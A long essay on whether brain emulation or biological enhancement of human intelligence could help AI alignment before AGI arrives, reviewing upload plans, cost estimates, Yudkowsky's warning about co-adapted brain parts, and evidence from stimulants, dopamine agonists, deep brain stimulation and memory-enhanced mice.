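To make an upload, researchers would have to record living brains to learn how neurons behave, map the structure of one particular brain, and run a model that combines the two. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls such a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

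Mapping is the most advanced part. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, the most of any brain reconstruction so far, according to ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. That article gives about 125 million connections, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million, presumably because the two figures are based on different definitions of a connection.

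A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest detailed maps of mammal brains each cover about a cubic millimetre. The mouse map contains about 120,000 neurons. The human map covers less than a millionth of the brain, and as of 2025 people had fully checked only 104 of the map's roughly 16,000 cells.

The price of mapping a brain is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to around $100 billion.

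But a wiring map alone isn't a working brain. Days after the release of the fly map, developer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of the network to the video game *Doom*. He fed the game's images to the model's visual neurons and used the resulting activity to move, turn and shoot. As ilSoftware.it points out, the developers chose which cells controlled which commands, so the game doesn't show that the model behaves like a fly.

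Models that scientists can compare with the animal provide better evidence. Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming, and worm models reproduce basic behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues still find large gaps in the data. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell individual cells apart. The closest recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system.

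The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have known its wiring for nearly forty years. Yet *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) still had to argue for collecting the data needed to model it fully. That would take several kinds of experiment on each of many animals.

### The plan for uploads before 2040

In 2023, David Dalrymple (davidad) presented what he called "a concrete plan that might work to get human uploads before 2040", given unlimited funding. Its purpose was to run alignment researchers faster without having to make them smarter. He discussed it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) with the organiser, jacobjacob, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote an influential 2008 roadmap for brain emulation.

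The plan relies on expansion microscopy. Technicians would slice a preserved brain and swell the tissue to eleven times its size in each direction, making its synapses, the junctions between neurons, visible under light microscopes. Software would trace the wiring, and machine learning would turn the static scan into equations for the brain's activity. Researchers could test the process on organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. They would record a living organoid's activity, then scan the organoid and check whether the model reproduced the recording.

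During the discussion, Davidad estimated the cost of imaging a whole human brain. After expansion, a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres fills about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, or $120 billion at $200,000 each. About 300 synchrotron beamlines, which use X-rays produced by particle accelerators, might do the job for $3 billion if the method became ten times faster, but they can distinguish very few kinds of chemical label.

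That limitation matters because davidad thought a scan must capture the proteins in neurons' membranes. He reasoned that people react too quickly for thought to depend on slow chemical processes, so a scan could ignore much of what goes on inside a cell and concentrate on synapses and cell membranes. But the membrane proteins control how a neuron responds, and he expected at least dozens of importantly different kinds. A scan would have to show how much of each kind is in each place, perhaps by giving each its own pattern of fluorescent colours. He was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, would be.

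Another participant worried more about finding the source of errors. When a simulation disagrees with living tissue, the cause could be an error in the simulation, the scan or the recording, or some part of biology that nobody has considered. Researchers could spend years adjusting the model without finding out which.

Benson-Tilsen raised the most damaging objection in the comments, pointing out that most valuable thinking takes minutes or longer, not seconds, and may depend on lasting changes to synapses. An upload without those changes might answer questions about what it already knew but be unable to learn a new subject. Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if people could divide a hard problem into small pieces that need no memory, but he was unsure whether that was possible.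 He also said he no longer worked on uploading, partly because he didn't think even uploads that could learn would save the world.

An upload that couldn't learn would start from the same place each morning, so Ines could not have built one change on another.

Scanning has become much more practical since then. Davidad estimated that it would take a single microscope six million years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) puts the figure at about 900,000 years for the best existing expansion method. Combining that method with faster microscopes, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution, could reduce the microscope time to 16,000 years and the cost to perhaps $4 billion.

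Researchers have made no comparable progress on learning. According to the same assessment, most brain models still keep the strength of every synapse fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. To find the rules for how synapses change, researchers would probably have to grow neurons, stimulate them and take them apart at set times. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

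Uploads might also be slower and more expensive than their supporters hoped. According to the assessment's estimates, each one would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at up to about five times human speed. At five times human speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give twenty years of thinking time instead of four thousand. Better chips could improve these figures, but the first uploads would probably lack the speed that much of the case for emulation depends on.

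### Could any of it arrive before AGI?

In 2023, *We have to Upgrade* gave a timeline of about 15 years until people could upgrade themselves and about 6 until they lost control of AI. One commenter thought the 15-year figure had essentially no chance of being right, because no prototype existed even for chimpanzees and human testing alone could take 15 years.

Current estimates for brain emulation are longer still. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task" in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, if work on smaller brains succeeds, and says the human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* was more hopeful, citing a 48% chance of brain emulation by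 2039 on Manifold, a prediction market. Another replied that Manifold's odds are not very informative about distant events, because its users have strong incentives to bet on questions that resolve soon.

Reprogenetics would also be slow, because an enhanced child needs 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, as a commenter on *New cause area* notes. A child born in 2027 after ordinary embryo selection, with a gain of about 5 points, would start work around 2047 to 2052. Benson-Tilsen himself talks about strong enhancement being ready in 40 or 50 years, which means the 2060s or 2070s.

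Even the slower AI forecasts leave little time for embryo selection to help. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming it arrives before 2100. It counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On that forecast, children selected as embryos today would begin their careers at about the time AGI arrived. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts AGI much sooner, probably within five to ten years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months, or grows six- to eightfold each year.

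The strong methods therefore depend on a long pause in AI development, and the best-known recent proposal for slowing down would provide far too little time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace to gain "an extra year or two". That might allow more testing of AI systems, but a child born at the start would be only one or two years old at the end.

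Benson-Tilsen replies that no one should be very confident that AGI will arrive soon, for example more than 80% sure of it within 15 years. He also agrees that a pause should be the top priority, but says that in the long run people would "still need an out", meaning a way to end the danger rather than postpone it. If strong enhancement is that way out, he thinks having it ready in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about a percentage point, even if AGI is more likely than not within 15 years.

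A simple model suggests that his figure is reasonable. Suppose that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, and that enhanced researchers add 0.2 to the chance of solving alignment if they are ready before it arrives. The 0.2 is the made-up value of *g* used earlier. The table shows how many percentage points enhancement would add overall.

| Median time until AGI | Enhancement ready in 40 years | Enhancement ready in 50 years |
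|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 15 years | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 40 years, after a long pause | 10 | 8.4 |

Speeding up enhancement by a decade adds about 1.2 points if the median is 15 years, which is close to his estimate, and about a quarter of a point if the median is 7 years. A pause that moved the median from 15 years to 40 would add about 7 points to the value of enhancement ready in 40 years, far more than finishing a decade earlier would. The model favors enhancement because it assumes the new researchers' work takes no time. Even so, it supports his view that a pause comes first, and it shows that enhancement is worth much less to someone who expects any pause to be short.

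Shulman's comment suggests that enhanced people could help in a smaller way without keeping up with AI. He thought enhancement could be useful if many people had it before AGI, but that they could match AI systems for only a few weeks or months afterwards, because the systems would keep improving quickly while human brains stayed much the same. Enhanced people would therefore have to help mainly by making better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. Implants might also let American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty. A slightly better decision at the right time could matter a great deal, so modest improvements are more useful than they seem. But Shulman didn't expect much from the methods available before AGI, so the gain would probably be small.

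He found emulation more promising if attempted with the help of an early AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long that would take if AI did all the work that computers can do. Learning the rules neurons follow would take 3 to 12 months, because the cells have to grow. Testing on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. Done one after another, the steps would take 7 to 20 months. The extra year or two that Amodei wanted might be long enough, but only if it came after AGI had arrived and people could already trust the AI designing the uploads.

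## Why might changing a brain damage the mind?

Even if one of these methods arrived in time, it would have to improve a working brain without breaking it. In his January 2009 warning, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect trouble, based on how evolution builds brains. His reasoning therefore applies to any method that changes how a brain works, from an implant to an edited upload.

### Parts that evolved together

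A mutation that alters one part of the brain usually spreads only if the altered part works well with the rest of the brain as it is at the time. Over many generations, each part comes to rely on the others behaving in a particular way. Yudkowsky argues that the rest of the brain is an environment to which the frontal cortex, for example, has adapted, just as the whole animal has adapted to its climate and predators. If someone changes the rest of the brain, the frontal cortex is no longer in the environment it evolved for.

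Natural selection makes brains robust only against conditions that actually occur. Human ancestors lost single neurons all the time, so brains cope well with that. No ancestor had a frontal cortex twice the normal size, so selection didn't favour brains that could cope with one. A solution to an old problem sometimes also solves a new one, but Yudkowsky expects that quite often it doesn't.

A large enhancement would take some part of the brain outside the tested range. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that more of what made us human would make us better still. If the frontal cortex grew on the way from ape to human, it is tempting to enlarge it further, but its relative size also affects which signals dominate the rest of the brain. (Anatomists still dispute whether the human frontal cortex is unusually large for a primate with such a big brain, so even the starting point is uncertain.)

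### Williams syndrome and psychosis

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a rare condition in which people lack about 25 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. They are extremely sociable and, as children, show little fear of strangers. They have great difficulty with arithmetic and shapes, but many talk fluently. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky attributes this pattern to an imbalance in the brain. The back of the brain is smaller than normal while the frontal lobes are largely spared, so signals from the front dominate. Those signals direct attention to people and speech, and verbal abilities get most of the practice.

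Later research supports only part of this account. Brain scans do show that some regions are reduced more than others. But children with Williams syndrome usually start talking late, whereas Yudkowsky wrote that they start early, and their language is strong mainly in comparison with their spatial ability. One commenter on his essay noted that linguists find grammatical errors in their speech that casual listeners miss. Another suggested that these children practise the one skill they can, as people without arms become dexterous with their feet. That commenter agreed that practice wouldn't explain the missing fear of strangers. The missing genes also seem to disturb the connections between the frontal cortex and the amygdala, which helps people respond to threats. The relative size of brain regions is therefore at most part of the explanation.

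People with an extra copy of the same stretch of DNA provide better support for Yudkowsky's view. They often have delayed speech and severe social anxiety. Missing a copy makes children approach strangers, while children with an extra copy tend to be afraid of them, so the brain works within narrow limits for at least some genes. But neither condition is a failed enhancement, and losing about 25 genes is a large injury, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a small, well-chosen change.

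His second example is psychosis, which he describes as a general way for brains to fail, much as fever accompanies many different illnesses. Drugs, brain tumours and lack of sleep can all cause it. He concludes that the brain cannot be very robust if a chemical imbalance too subtle for scientists to identify can make someone lose touch with reality.

Yudkowsky mentioned two hypotheses about schizophrenia, too much dopamine in one place and too little glutamate in another, and both still have support. Many people with schizophrenia produce too much dopamine in one brain region, and ketamine, which blocks a type of glutamate receptor, can briefly cause similar symptoms in healthy people. But his phrase "gentle little neurotransmitter imbalance" understates how much has gone wrong. Schizophrenia also involves hundreds of genetic variants and differences in brain structure, and an antipsychotic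 that US regulators approved in 2024 acts on receptors for acetylcholine, another signalling chemical.

About 3 in 100 people have a psychotic episode at some point. That is a high rate for unaltered brains, although the other 97 go through illness, grief and bad sleep without one. Psychosis matters here mainly because very different disturbances can damage the judgement a person needs to notice that something is wrong. The cause can also be hard to work out from the symptoms. Yudkowsky once wrongly concluded that a paranoid young man at a college had schizophrenia. If Ines became paranoid after her sixth change, her colleagues would have to consider six changes and fifteen pairs of changes that might have interacted.

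### When changes add up

Yudkowsky's argument ends with two questions about making a series of changes to a brain. He asks whether the fifth change is more likely to break something because the brain is already further outside its tested range, and whether the sixth will reveal that the earlier ones have used up all its tolerance. He gives no evidence on either question, though the answers matter a great deal to someone who plans to make many changes.

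Suppose that each change has a 2% chance of causing a lasting breakdown. The chance of still being sound after ten changes is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Now suppose that the risk grows by 2 percentage points each time, from 2% for the first change to 20% for the tenth. The chance of getting through all ten is then

0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94 × … × 0.80 ≈ 0.31.

The risk could also fall, because a smarter person may become better at changing her own brain. In the last column of the table, each change is a tenth less risky than the one before. All the numbers are invented.

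| Changes made | Still sound if the risk stays at 2% | If it rises by 2 points each time | If it falls by a tenth each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 92% |
| 10 | 82% | 31% | 88% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.7% | 84% |
| 40 | 45% | almost 0 | 82% |

Yudkowsky's race against madness is between fragility and skill, the last two columns. Fragility raises the risk as the brain moves away from its original design, while skill lowers it. If skill outweighs fragility early, forty changes are only slightly more dangerous than ten, but if fragility outweighs skill, nobody reaches forty changes.

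Early results would do little to show which column applies. One person's chance of surviving the first three changes is 94% if the risk stays constant and 88% if it rises. Among 100 volunteers, about 6 would break down on average in the first case and 12 in the second, a difference that chance could easily hide. In the model, every breakdown is also permanent and immediately visible, but in practice a saved copy might undo some breakdowns and others might take time to appear.

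### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the general worry into a test for particular enhancements, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. The test is to ask, if a proposed change would be an enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Without a good answer, there is a considerable risk that the change has a hidden drawback. They count a change as an enhancement if it makes part of a person work better than it does in its normal healthy state or adds a new ability, even if the person doesn't benefit overall, so sweat glands that produced more sweat would qualify.

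One good answer is that the trade-off has changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. A bigger brain was therefore hard to fuel when food was scarce, and a baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both constraints, so Bostrom and Sandberg say that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb would pass the test.

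Another answer is that people want something other than what evolution favours. Contraception is a clear example, since evolution had no reason to provide it. In such cases the enhancer still has to identify how the change would reduce survival or reproduction, and decide that the reduction is acceptable. If she can't identify how, the change might have a serious side effect she doesn't know about. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, gives the example of mice that scientists engineered to have better memories, which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

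Evolution may also have been unable to produce the trait, just as no organism can grow a silicon chip. In other cases, evolution hasn't had enough time. A recessive mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. The ability to digest milk in adulthood began to spread only 5,000 to 10,000 years ago, and about 35% of the world's adults have it. Pills containing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, give everyone else the same ability, and they clearly pass the test.

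Evolution can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse, even though a large one would help. The appendix may be an example. It easily becomes infected, so people might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is even more likely to become infected. Surgery can remove it in one step. A drug that shrank it would fail the test, because evolution could have made smaller appendices, they would still cause trouble today, and people have no reason to want more infections.

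Of the mental enhancements that *The Wisdom of Nature* assesses, using stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil to reduce sleep comes closest to failing. People with plenty of food could safely sleep less if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, and losing those might be harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg neither approve nor reject the drugs.

Many mental enhancements would probably be in the same position. Ines's first change let her hold more steps of a proof in mind. This ability may never have evolved because hunter-gatherers had no use for long proofs, in which case the change passes. Or a small working memory may help people ignore what is irrelevant, and the change would make her easily distracted. When plausible explanations conflict, Bostrom and colleagues recommend weighing their probabilities, then either taking the risk, looking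 for more evidence or giving up the enhancement.

Critics have objected that the test wrongly assumes evolution's designs are the best possible. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution would only make the test too strict, so a change that still passed would deserve more confidence. They also present the test as a complement to clinical trials that is useful while nobody fully understands the biology.

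The reply works for one change at a time, but a series of changes is harder to judge. They suggest that better abstract reasoning might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell, navigation and detecting motion. An office worker can spare some of each. A second enhancement that used more of the same cortex could pass the test for the same reason, yet the two together might leave her unable to cross a road safely. Someone who has already made nine changes should therefore apply the test to the brain she has now, but no brain like that has been through natural selection, so the evolutionary record offers little help.

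Yudkowsky (1996) stated the older, informal version of the challenge in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He took the name from Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes first a mouse and then a man brilliant, and both later lose what they gained. He soon added "probably" to the rule, and in 2009 he said he would rather call it a principle.

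The principle is about reproduction, so a change could benefit a person even if it lowered their reproductive success. One commenter in 2009 imagined a gene that produces geniuses who want only one child. The principle also covers only simple changes that a mutation could easily have produced. Evolution may never have tried a coordinated change to a hundred parts of the brain, so the principle gives no reason to expect a hidden drawback. But according to the 2009 argument, such changes are also the hardest to get right. Yudkowsky imagined an advanced AI that could alter one thing while adjusting the five that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. A person working alone might not know which twenty-five other things to adjust.

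Yudkowsky himself gave a reason for more optimism in *Re: improvement via evolution* (2002). He argued that complex systems are not necessarily harder to improve, because evolution has produced single genes that control many parts together, so one mutation can adjust them all at once. Brain size may work this way, since it grew too quickly in human ancestors for the genetic controls to be very complicated. This helps someone who edits an embryo, which still has to grow a brain, but not someone who edits an upload made from an adult, because growth has finished and she would be changing the wiring directly.

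### Changes that might avoid the problem

Some changes might not upset the balance between parts. Replying to the 2009 essay, the economist Robin Hanson thought it "pretty obvious" that a brain would still work if all its parts ran faster in the same proportion. He also thought that adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere was a good bet, and that researchers could then search for better relative sizes. Evolution had limited control over the speed and number of the brain's components, so the fact that these changes didn't evolve is no evidence that they would do harm.

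His argument about speed is convincing for uploads. If a computer calculates every step of the model a hundred times as fast, all the signals keep their order and relative timing. One commenter objected that brains have no single clock and that learning depends on real intervals of time. This would be a problem when a fast upload like Ines dealt with the outside world, because a colleague's one-second pause would last a hundred seconds for her. She could avoid most of the problem by living in a simulated environment that ran at her own speed. No known treatment speeds up every part of a living brain equally, so the argument applies only to uploads, and Ines found that speed alone isn't enough even for them.

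Adding neurons is less safe, because not everything can stay in proportion. If the number of neurons doubles and each keeps the same number of connections, each connects to half as large a share of the brain. Keeping the share the same would require twice as many connections per neuron, and four times as many in total. Either choice changes how the network behaves. Comparative anatomy gives Hanson some support, since the human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Evolution seems to have scaled up the primate brain without redesigning all of it, though this took millions of years and natural selection could eliminate the failures.

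Another commenter defended a form of reprogenetics that would spread existing combinations of genes linked to high intelligence. This is a good answer to the argument from co-adapted parts. Each generation reshuffles genes, so a variant can become common only if it works reasonably well in many different brains. Selecting embryos for such variants should be fairly safe as long as the result stays within the present human range. This answer is much weaker for the extreme scores that iterated meiotic selection is meant to reach.

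Biological systems may also be sturdier than Yudkowsky suggests. One commenter cited systems biology research on robustness and said that most biological systems don't depend on exact concentrations of active chemicals. The commenter added that a system that resists accidental imbalance will also resist a deliberate one. Regular coffee drinkers, for instance, develop a tolerance to caffeine. Robustness therefore reduces the danger from drugs and other mild changes (*h*), but it may also reduce the benefit (*g*).

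A related objection is that the brain can rewire itself. People can recover lost skills after severe brain damage, so someone might adjust to a slightly larger frontal cortex and be ready for another small increase a few years later. If so, small changes with long gaps would be much safer than Yudkowsky's argument implies, which would support the slow enhancement that he and Soares now favour. But recovery from damage shows that a brain can work around a missing part, and adjusting to an unusually strong one may be different. Uploads running at a hundred times human speed could fit three years of adjustment into eleven days. They would have to be able to learn, however, and davidad expected that uploads made by any method he knew of could not.

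Finally, several commenters pointed out that energy is no longer scarce. One said that nearly every proposed enhancement uses resources that Stone Age people couldn't spare. Scarcity could explain why evolution didn't make a useful change whose main drawback was the extra food it required, such as faster brain growth in infancy. Such changes could be worthwhile now, although another commenter warned that by-products of a faster metabolism might speed up ageing. But extra energy doesn't make the altered parts work together. However much electricity the laboratory bought for Ines, the parts of her brain would still have evolved to work with each other as they were before her first edit.

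## What do real changes to brains show?

Doctors and experimenters already alter working brains with drugs and electrodes, and geneticists have bred animals with better memories. Nobody has made a person much more intelligent in any of these ways, but the results are the best direct evidence on whether changing cognition also disturbs judgement, mood or motives. People who are naturally very intelligent offer another kind of evidence, because if high ability strained the brain, they should have mental breakdowns more often than other people.

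### Stimulants and hard problems

Many healthy people take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), modafinil or dextroamphetamine to help them study or work. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared single doses of these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate raised performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, mainly through better recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and impulse control (0.27). Modafinil raised it by 0.12. On an IQ scale, these averages would be about 3 and 2 points, though temporarily doing better on an attention test is not the same as becoming more intelligent.

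Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve cognition, but their estimate for it is also 0.21. With a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.47, that estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the drug works. All the true effects may be smaller than these estimates, because another 22 papers lacked usable data and many found no benefit.

Most of the tests measured one simple ability at a time. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested the same drugs on a harder task. Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 each took all three drugs and a placebo, in random order and at least a week apart, without knowing which was which. Each time, they had to choose from 10 or 12 items to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value for their weight solves the easiest problems, but the others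 require a systematic search.

The volunteers found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But on the drugs they worked for longer, moved more items in and out, and ended up with slightly less valuable knapsacks. Each move also achieved less, as if the problem had become about 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The first full knapsack they tried had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing more randomly.

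| Drug | Average effect on simple tests (Roberts and colleagues) | Extra time per knapsack (Bowman and colleagues) | Extra moves per knapsack (Bowman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 29 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 0.21, but could be chance | 19 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 9 seconds, but could be chance | 1.9, but could be chance |

The best performers lost the most. People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. Luck on the day would weaken the link between a person's results in two sessions, but it wouldn't normally reverse it. It is harder to explain why people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs act in similar ways. The experiment had only 40 volunteers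 and used one dose of each drug, so somebody should repeat it before anyone relies on the reversal. If the reversal is real, stimulants would be a poor choice for the exceptionally able people an alignment programme would recruit.

Roberts and colleagues also note that people who take these drugs believe in them more than the evidence justifies, and cite an earlier review which concluded that the drugs may lead people to overestimate their own performance. This overconfidence could matter more for alignment than the wasted effort, because the main reason to want smarter researchers is that they would know when they were wrong.

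Electrical stimulation can also involve a trade-off. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a small 2013 experiment in which Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh passed a weak current through people's skulls during a number-learning task. Stimulating one part of the brain helped people learn the material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating a different part had the opposite effect. An experimenter who measured only the speed of learning would have missed the drawback of stimulating the first part.

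### Drugs that change what people want

The clearest evidence that a small chemical change can alter motives comes from treating Parkinson's disease. Patients gradually lose the brain cells that produce dopamine, which makes it hard to move. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate dopamine and help with movement, but they also act on the brain's reward pathways, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse-control disorders.

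In a 2010 study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17.1% of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports nearly the same difference in Luxembourg, where 15.4% of 253 patients taking agonists had a disorder, compared with 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would produce a disorder in roughly one in ten or twelve patients taking them.

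Reported rates of impulse-control problems in Parkinson's patients vary widely. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found a disorder in 9 of 217 patients, about 4%. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulse-control behaviour, though this included excessive hobbies and compulsive use of their medicine. Differences in questions and definitions probably explain much of the gap, so comparisons within a single study are safer to rely on than any one rate.

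Nobody assigned the agonists at random in these studies. Doctors tend to prescribe them to younger patients, who may be more prone to such disorders anyway. But there are good reasons to think the drugs are partly responsible. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that the risk rose with the dose. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among patients who had stopped taking agonists than among those still on them. Doctors have also seen these disorders in people without Parkinson's disease who took agonists for restless legs.

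The Spanish patients who developed these problems were more likely to have had similar ones before, or to have been impulsive before they became ill. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to choose volunteers carefully, since screening might exclude the people most at risk. But it wouldn't exclude everyone at risk, and the problems might not appear during a short trial. When Binck and colleagues followed 156 patients for two years, the disorders became more common among those taking agonists.

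Whether the patients' values had changed depends partly on what they thought of their new behaviour. Toś, Grażyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Impulse Control Disorders in the Polish Population of Patients with Parkinson's Disease*, describe people who cannot resist a strong, pressing desire. A patient who gambles away her savings and hates herself for it has mainly lost control, and she might ask for help. The change is closer to value drift if she now thinks gambling is a fine way to spend her savings. A survey that counts gamblers puts both cases in the same category. Either kind of patient could be dangerous in charge of an AI project, but one who approves of her new behaviour is less likely to warn her colleagues.

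Some changes in motivation are harmless or even welcome. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes research by Nora Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made mathematical exercises seem more interesting. Most researchers would be glad of that. Ines might approve of it both before and afterwards, as long as she didn't become so interested in the mathematics that she stopped caring whether it helped with alignment.

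### Electrodes and personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send regular electrical pulses into the brain, most often to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Some patients and relatives have reported changes in personality afterwards. The evidence is disputed, partly because the disease and its drugs can also change personality.

One study suggests that patients may not notice the change. *Becoming more oneself?*, a review, reports that Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before surgery and three months afterwards. The patients became more impulsive and less persistent. Close relatives also said the patients thought less about the consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this. The relatives could have been mistaken, since they knew about the operation and may have been looking for changes. If the relatives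 were right, asking an enhanced person whether she still thinks before she acts would not be enough to find out.

*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, a small study from 2025, reports worse results. Of 17 patients with electrodes, 12 said they had become less extraverted and 11 said they had become less conscientious. Fourteen of 17 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to feeling anxious and upset. But the patients and relatives were judging from memory, typically about four years after treatment began, and Parkinson's disease gets worse over that time. Ten of the 15 patients who received medicine through a pump and had no electrodes also said they had become less conscientious, so it is hard to attribute that change to the electrodes.

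Other patients had better experiences. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers asked 49 patients which of their characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners rated those traits, and the ratings rose after surgery. This is reassuring about the traits patients had thought to protect, but it isn't evidence about traits they didn't list. A review of qualitative studies, *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, includes Thomson's interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months later. Some patients seemed to regain the personality they had before they became ill.

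That result makes the comparison with enhancement harder. A sick person may change by becoming more like they were before the illness, which cannot happen to a healthy volunteer. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) also reports a lack of randomised trials. Without them, researchers cannot reliably separate the effect of the electrodes from the effects of the illness, the medication and the relief of being able to move again.

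A Dutch case shows how someone might endorse a harmful change to their own mind. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man of 62 whose brain stimulation made him manic. He behaved recklessly and ran up serious debts. Reducing the stimulation ended the mania but left him unable to get out of bed. His doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He accepted the damage to his judgement because the alternative was worse. His doctors could ask him only because switching off the device restored his judgement. An edited gene has no such switch, and a person who had changed gradually might refuse to use one.

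### Mice that learned faster

Bostrom and colleagues cited mice with better memories as an example of an enhancement with a hidden cost, and the details show how easily researchers can miss such a cost. In 1999, Joe Tsien's group gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, one component of the NMDA receptor. This receptor helps strengthen the connection between two neurons when both are active at about the same time. Young animals have proportionally more NR2B, which keeps the receptor open for longer and makes connections easier to strengthen. The altered mice kept this youthful property as adults and did better on several tests of learning and memory. Wang, Cui and colleagues later used the same method to enhance memory in rats (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009).

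The extra NR2B also appeared in parts of the brain that process pain. According to *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, the altered mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly after injections that caused inflammation. In these tests, according to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, the altered mice were more sensitive to touch than ordinary mice with the same injury one and three days after one of the injections. Drugs that block NR2B receptors reduced the sensitivity that inflammation causes.

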